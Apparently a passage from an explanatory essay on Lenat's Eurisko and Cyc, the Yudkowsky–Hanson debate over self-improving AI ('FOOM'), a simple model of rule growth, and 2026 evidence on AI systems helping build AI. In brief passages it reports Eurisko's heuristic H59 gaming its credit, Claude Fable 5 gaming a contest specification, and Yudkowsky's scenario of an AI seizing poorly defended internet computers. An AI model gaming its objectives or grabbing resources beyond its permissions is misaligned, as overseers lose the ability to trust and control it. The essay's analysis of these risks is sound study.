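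He also asked whether Cyc was necessary or whether something simpler might do. He answered, "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically." He guessed that most applications would combine several methods, including neural networks and Cyc.

Cycorp, the company Lenat formed to continue the work, later presented Cyc as an alternative to machine learning. Its *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) criticizes machine learning for finding correlations rather than causes, needing a great deal of training data and being unable to explain its results. Lenat returned to the combined approach in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, which he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in the summer of 2023, weeks before Lenat's death. They argued that language models produce text that is plausible but not reliably correct, and proposed combining them with a system like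 Cyc, which can show every step of an argument and the source of each fact.

In the 1980s, Lenat argued that Cyc would make machine learning possible. By 2023, machines had learned an enormous amount without it, and he was instead offering Cyc as a way to make them dependable. *A Community driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) describes the project as continuing and treats his 1995 question as still open.

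### Whether the conclusion followed

Lenat argued that a discovery program needs broad everyday knowledge to keep making discoveries, and that people must write this knowledge down before a program can learn for itself.

The failures of AM and Eurisko support the first part less well than he suggested. AM lacked common sense about arithmetic, and facts about rivers and weddings would not have supplied it. More facts also would not have provided the better notation that Lenat had recommended only two years before the 1985 article, or the reusable concepts that Haase called for. Lenat could reply that everyday knowledge would have helped the programs through analogy, but he never reported an analogy that restarted a stalled run.

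In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, a 1987 paper, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued against another possible solution, more computing power. They cited Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. For one compound, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. Each kind of chemical knowledge given to the program let it rule out more of them, until one was left. A search without this knowledge would have needed about 43 million processors to match Dendral.

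But Dendral's knowledge came from expert chemists, so its example supports giving a mathematics program more mathematics. Lenat had briefly tried this with AM by adding rules about numbers. He and Feigenbaum conceded that they had much less evidence for the value of broad knowledge, so they called it a hypothesis rather than a principle.

The second part of Lenat's argument, that people should enter the knowledge by hand, has held up less well. Wolfram wholeheartedly agreed that a useful AI needs a great deal of knowledge about the world, but this doesn't settle how it should get that knowledge. Lenat had considered letting a machine grow up among people as a child does, but chose entering knowledge by hand as the practical route. In 1995 he used a pair of sentences to show why text alone would not be enough: "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and "The police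 arrested the demonstrators because they advocated violence." The reader has to know who "they" are in each, and Lenat wrote that statistics and word frequencies do not resolve such questions. Language models trained on large amounts of text now routinely resolve them without handwritten axioms.

Those models also let researchers test the first part again. In the FERMAT experiments, a language model generated better measures of mathematical interest than people had. Its broad training data may have helped, though Tsoukalas and colleagues did not compare it with a model trained only on mathematics. For Lenat's own programs, the natural test was to run Eurisko's heuristics with and without Cyc's knowledge and see whether that knowledge delayed the fall in their hit rate. He had promised to return to discovery this way in the mid-1990s, but he never reported doing so.

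## Eurisko in arguments about self-improving AI

Lenat never reported resuming work on Eurisko, but other writers kept citing it. Most of them wanted to know what would happen if a machine could improve itself, and Eurisko was one of the few attempts to build such a machine.

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler used Eurisko in *Engines of Creation*, his book on nanotechnology, the building of machines molecule by molecule. Drexler expected computers to take over much of the design work. He retold the story of the two tournaments, including Lenat's pruning and the 60/40 split, and predicted that engineers would work alongside programs like Eurisko, which would propose designs for other software to simulate. His argument did not require that Eurisko's changes to its own rules build on one another. The Traveller fleets are fair evidence for such a partnership, although engineers rarely have a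 simulator as exact and easy to run as a game's rules. The chip work was closer to real engineering, and Gibbons made only one of the new devices Eurisko designed.

### Yudkowsky's explanation of why Eurisko stopped

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, discussed Eurisko in late 2008 during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to improve itself might go from modest ability to far beyond human ability in weeks or even hours, a jump he called "FOOM". He wanted to explain why Eurisko, which had edited its own rules decades earlier, had made no such jump.

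Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, starts with a simpler program, an optimizing compiler, which translates other programs into machine code and makes them run faster. If it processes its own source code, the result is a faster compiler that makes the same improvements, so a second round gains nothing. He allows an exception for a compiler that normally runs out of time before trying every improvement, because it would find a few more once it ran faster. If the first round makes it 20 per cent faster, the second might bring the total to 24 per cent and the third to 24.8, but the total would never pass 25.

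He found Eurisko more interesting because its rules could change the rules that made the changes. People cannot rewire their own brains, and natural selection does not redesign natural selection, so he considered Eurisko's loop more closed than either. He called it possibly "the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built", but it "ran out of steam". Its edits were either blind or made by simple procedures, and it lacked what he called insight, meaning knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve. His example is calculus, which made many physics problems easy at once. Without insight, a program can only try small changes to what it already has.

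Yudkowsky mentions Lenat's pruning, but his only reference for Eurisko is Johnson's article, and he describes the winner of an American tournament as a world champion. There is also little evidence for his two main claims, that Eurisko improved its means of improvement and that it then ran down. The best documented case of the first is R26, which produced a better version of itself, but Lenat describes only that one step. LessWrong's entry on Eurisko therefore goes beyond the record in calling it one of the first recursively self-improving systems. There are no published figures on whether Eurisko ran down.

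A week later, in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky gave the idea a mathematical form. A bond that pays $10 a year gives its owner $30 after three years if the owner spends the interest. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the income itself grows:

```
interest spent:        y = m·t
interest reinvested:   dy/dt = m·y,   so   y = e^(m·t)
```

He used the equation to show what changes when a process feeds its output back into itself, though he did not believe anyone could describe a real AI by solving such an equation. Evolution produced human brains, brains produced methods of research, and those methods produced knowledge and machines. The brains stayed nearly the same while everything they produced grew. An AI that redesigned its own algorithms would use the knowledge at the end of this chain to improve the intelligence at the start. He expected such an AI either to level off quickly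 or to improve very rapidly, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. In his view, Eurisko and the compiler had levelled off because they were so much less capable than the people who wrote them.

He used evolution to argue that a more capable system need not level off. The human brain is about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and evolution did not slow down noticeably in producing it. If blind search met no diminishing returns up to that point, he argued, an intelligent search should do at least as well. However, evolution never improved its own search methods, and Eurisko, his main example of a program that did, had stopped improving.

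### Hanson's reply

Hanson objected in a comment that Yudkowsky had speculated about why Eurisko slowed down without discussing Lenat's own theory, the one behind Cyc. In *I Heart Cyc*, Hanson (2008) then summed up that theory as the lesson that "architecture is overrated". He thought anyone who rated Eurisko so highly ought to take its creator's conclusion seriously.

FOOM is more plausible if a program's design matters most, because one good redesign might then put it far ahead of everything else. If knowledge matters most, a program has to acquire it piece by piece, and others can acquire it too. Hanson added that Cyc still held only a small fraction of common sense, so nobody should expect human-level AI soon.

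Yudkowsky answered by proposing to replace every English name inside a program with a random string of letters and see what the program could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with little more than counting and some logic, because its supposed knowledge of the world was in the minds of the people reading the names. Hanson replied that replacing every word a person heard or spoke would wreck that person's ability to hold a conversation, so the test could not fairly measure the knowledge behind that ability.

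Eurisko's fleets would pass Yudkowsky's test, because a simulated battle gives the same result whether the program calls a weapon EnergyGun or G0417. AM's discovery of numbers would do less well, since Haase had objected that it depended largely on Lenat's choice of name.

Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, and he expected programs to be able to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing. Instead, language models learned from ordinary writing without Cyc. This supports his view that broad knowledge matters, but the models got that knowledge through a better way of learning, which is a matter of design.

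Hanson (2010) gave another reason for doubt, besides Cyc, in *Is the City-ularity Near?*, which compared a mind to New York. The city is worth trillions of dollars because of countless details that fit together, and nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce a vastly better city overnight. He thought minds would also improve gradually, because nobody knows enough to redesign so many interdependent parts at once.

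Eurisko's history partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. Dividing the rules into slots was a single idea about notation that improved every later edit, much as Yudkowsky said an insight would. But the idea came from Lenat and his colleagues, who carried it out slot by slot over years, which is closer to how Hanson thought minds improve.

### How many new rules each rule produces

Yudkowsky used a number from nuclear physics to describe the difference between self-improvement that levels off and self-improvement that takes off. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms, and physicists call the average number of further splits k. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built up a pile of uranium and graphite until k reached 1.0006. The reaction then doubled every two minutes, though it would have died away if k had been 0.9994.

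The same reasoning applies to heuristics. Suppose each rule produces r new rules of equal quality over its useful life, and the program starts with N rules:

```
total = N·(1 + r + r² + r³ + ...)

if r is below 1:     total = N / (1 - r)
if r is 1 or more:   the total keeps growing
```

Eurisko's mathematics run gives a rough value for r. If it started from the 50 rules into which Lenat had condensed most of AM's heuristics, and these led to the 11 valuable new ones, r is 11/50, or 0.22:

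```
starting rules              50
first generation            50 × 0.22   = 11
second generation           11 × 0.22   = 2.4
third generation            2.4 × 0.22  = 0.5

total in the long run       50 / 0.78   = about 64
```

On these figures, Eurisko would have found only about three more good rules, no matter how long it ran. The same formula applies to Yudkowsky's compiler with r = 0.2, since 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

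Other values of r show how much depends on which side of 1 a program falls:

| r | Total after 10 generations | Total in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 343 | 500 |
| 1.0 | 550 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 927 | no limit |

After ten generations, a program with r at 0.9 has more than a third as many rules as one with r at 1.1. Someone watching either program would see impressive growth and might not be able to tell whether it would stop.

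The figure of 0.22 is probably too high for Eurisko. A new rule counts as equal to its parents only if it is as good at producing further rules, and the one example Lenat quotes, about finding fast ways to compute inverse functions, does not produce rules at all. If only two of the 11 could produce rules, r for rule-making would be 0.04. Any starting rules beyond the 50 would also lower the figure. The 11 also reflect whatever help Lenat gave during the run, so the program's own r was lower still.

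The figure could be too low, though, because it assumes that the 50 rules had produced everything they ever would by the time the run ended after 500 hours. If every rule, old or new, went on producing 0.22 new ones in each further 500 hours, the total would double about every 1,740 hours, or ten weeks of continuous running, and would reach 365 after 5,000 hours. The 11 rules produced in the mathematics run are consistent with either continued growth or levelling off, but Liu's account, in which rules stopped producing much after a dozen or so uses, favours levelling off.

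A constant r is also unrealistic. An insight in Yudkowsky's sense would raise r for everything that followed. Hanson said in the same debate that many insights are small in scope and a few are large, and that a small one stops helping once the problems it applies to run out. That would make r rise and fall, and the average could stay near 1 for a long time. Yudkowsky considered such a balance very unlikely, but his argument treats a single self-improving program largely by itself. People who keep adding ideas and computers, as Lenat's group did, can keep a process going even when r is well below 1.

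The formula also leaves out computing power. If the number of rules doubles on the same machine, each rule gets half the time. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagined an AI getting round this by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet, and guessed that ten thousand times the computing power might make it improve ten times as fast. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. It can in one version of their model, but in another, which accounts for the growing size of the largest AI models, more of either is of little use without more of the other, so a shortage of computing power would slow the feedback down.

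### Whether rebuilding Eurisko would be dangerous

In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a LessWrong member, cousin_it, proposed that the forum write its own version of Eurisko. The member complained that nobody had reproduced such a famous result in almost thirty years and asked how anyone could know it was real.

Yudkowsky opposed the plan and was glad that Lenat had never published the code. He wanted to build what he called Friendly AI, a system whose goals would reliably stay good for people even as it rewrote itself. He argued that such a system would have to modify itself precisely, which required an exact theory of its intelligence. He saw Eurisko as an example of the alternative, in which a programmer throws together whatever works, and he called this "a path that leads to shattered planets, if it were followed far enough". He said that Eurisko had not followed it that far, but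 he did not know how many steps remained, and he thought that anything even slightly more capable than earlier attempts carried a noticeable risk.

Some replies treated this as absurd. One described a paper from a leading 2005 conference in which a simulated monkey learned to operate a light switch and a bell in a five-by-five grid playroom. The reply doubted that the monkey would take over the world. Another member answered that humans and great apes have very similar brains but very different achievements, so slow past progress was poor evidence of safety.

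The most sustained opposition came from a member called rwallace, who considered recursive self-improvement a figment of the imagination. rwallace argued that Eurisko's improvements to itself were trivial and that Lenat could have made them by hand. Its impressive results were fleets, which it could test using only the rules of the game. This is a fair reading of Lenat's papers. Finding a better fleet does not make a program better at finding rules, unless the general lessons carry over, as Lenat said the "nearly extreme" rule did.

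Then rwallace argued that a new version of a self-improving program should be tested mainly on whether it can write a good next version, but that this depends on whether the next version can write a good one in turn, and so on without end. Another member replied that the old version could instead give the new one hard programming problems whose answers are easy to check, since a program that solves those well will probably also write good successors. This works if skill at checkable problems goes with skill at problems that are hard to check. Eurisko had no such problems for testing its heuristics. It judged them by the credit they had earned, and H59 obtained that credit without being any good.

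There was also an argument that caution was the greater danger. Humanity needed better software to survive its other problems, rwallace wrote, and a young researcher who might have learned something crucial from rebuilding Eurisko could be frightened into making video games instead. A critic divided this scenario into six steps and gave each a probability:

```
progress depends on managing complexity better      0.5
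strong self-improvement is impossible               0.9
human-level AI is neither near nor dangerous        0.9
one such researcher is crucial                      0.1
fear of AI drives that researcher away              0.01
the time left for scientific progress is short      0.05

all six together:                                   about 1 in 50,000
```

Multiplying guessed probabilities like this makes almost any detailed story look improbable, and the steps are not independent. The scenario that worries Yudkowsky would also look less likely, because it requires that the rebuilt program work, that someone extend it, that the extension pass the threshold and that nobody stop it in time.

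Others doubted that Eurisko was anything to fear because they distrusted the program itself. A member called asciilifeform suspected that it was a "mechanical Turk", like the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside, because nobody but Lenat had seen the code. Defenders pointed to the two tournament wins, but sceptics replied that Lenat himself had won them. Richard Kennaway had put Lenat's three long papers online, but after half an hour with them cousin_it still could not work out what the main loop looked like. Recreating the program faithfully would have been a large creative project.

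The forum never settled the question, and the recovery of the code has made a rebuild unnecessary. The recovered code shows that Eurisko was a real program, which rules out the crudest form of asciilifeform's suspicion but does not settle how much Lenat contributed. Eurisko now runs on modern computers, but this does not test Yudkowsky's warning, because he was worried about what people would build next.

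### What one program can show about others

Eurisko refutes the simple idea that a program needs only access to its own rules to keep improving. It had that access for years, and for much of that time it produced mostly rubbish.

Eurisko's example cannot show that every self-modifying program will stop. Its r depended on its rules, its notation and the fields it worked in, and the same small group had written or chosen nearly all of these. Yudkowsky blamed the lack of insight, Lenat blamed first the notation and then the lack of knowledge, and Haase wanted a better way of forming concepts. Eurisko's stopping is compatible with all of these explanations. Distinguishing between them would have required running several versions of Eurisko that differed in one respect at a time, without a person pruning their rules.

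*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers a newer explanation of such slowdowns, based on present-day AI systems. It compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot in an orchard, which quickly picks the apples within its reach and leaves the higher ones to people. On this view, Eurisko slowed down because it had used up the easy improvements, much as Yudkowsky thought, and making it able to find harder ones would have helped more than running it longer. The comparison also suggests that a short trial can make an agent look more productive than it would be over a longer period, because the agent makes the easy improvements first.

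### AI research by AI in 2026

Companies now use AI systems to help build newer ones, so the question no longer depends on one program from the early 1980s. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduces simple economic models of this process in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Like the growth model, they address whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain itself.

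The most striking sign of faster progress comes from figures that OpenAI published in November 2026. They cover pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and give 13 models' log-perplexity, a measure of how badly each predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself was falling by about 2 per cent a year and is now falling by about 14 per cent.

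We would expect an acceleration like this if AI had begun to speed up its own development, but it has other possible causes. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger base models, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power took effect within a few months. If so, the steep line reflects a backlog being cleared and should flatten again.

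Other measures give mixed results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The later break in OpenAI's figures does not appear in two broader indices of ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that pretraining loss does not measure the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's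 loss curve in the hope of finding measures that would help AI companies avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

A more direct test is to have AI agents carry out whole research projects. Researchers who tried this reported early evidence in July 2026 that agents can do the engineering in AI research but struggle with other critical parts. A second model failed in the same ways. As long as people have to supply those parts, they limit how fast AI can improve itself. Eurisko had a similar dependence on people, since it relied on Lenat's group for its notation.

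The models do better on narrower tasks. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) describes a contest to train a small image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy as quickly as possible on one graphics processor. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 beat the best human time, which people had already put some effort into lowering. It also gamed the specification. Eurisko had the same problem with H59, so anyone counting improvements must first check that they are real.

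In August 2026 The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reported a case that looks closer to reproduction. Given a fairly vague instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained another model, Luna, by itself. But Luna is smaller than Sol, and for r to reach 1, a model would have to produce a successor at least as good as itself at producing successors. Anthropic had said in June that no system could yet design its own successor without human help, but that this might come sooner than most institutions were prepared for.

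Anthropic also estimated that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its work, whereas Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the Traveller win. Both figures are the developers' own estimates, and a small share of the decisions can include the most important ones. Lenat may have needed only a few minutes each morning to delete the rules that would have wasted Eurisko's next overnight run. To measure r for a current system, researchers would have to let it train several generations of successors, with human decisions and computing power held fixed, and check whether each generation improved on the last by as much as the one before.
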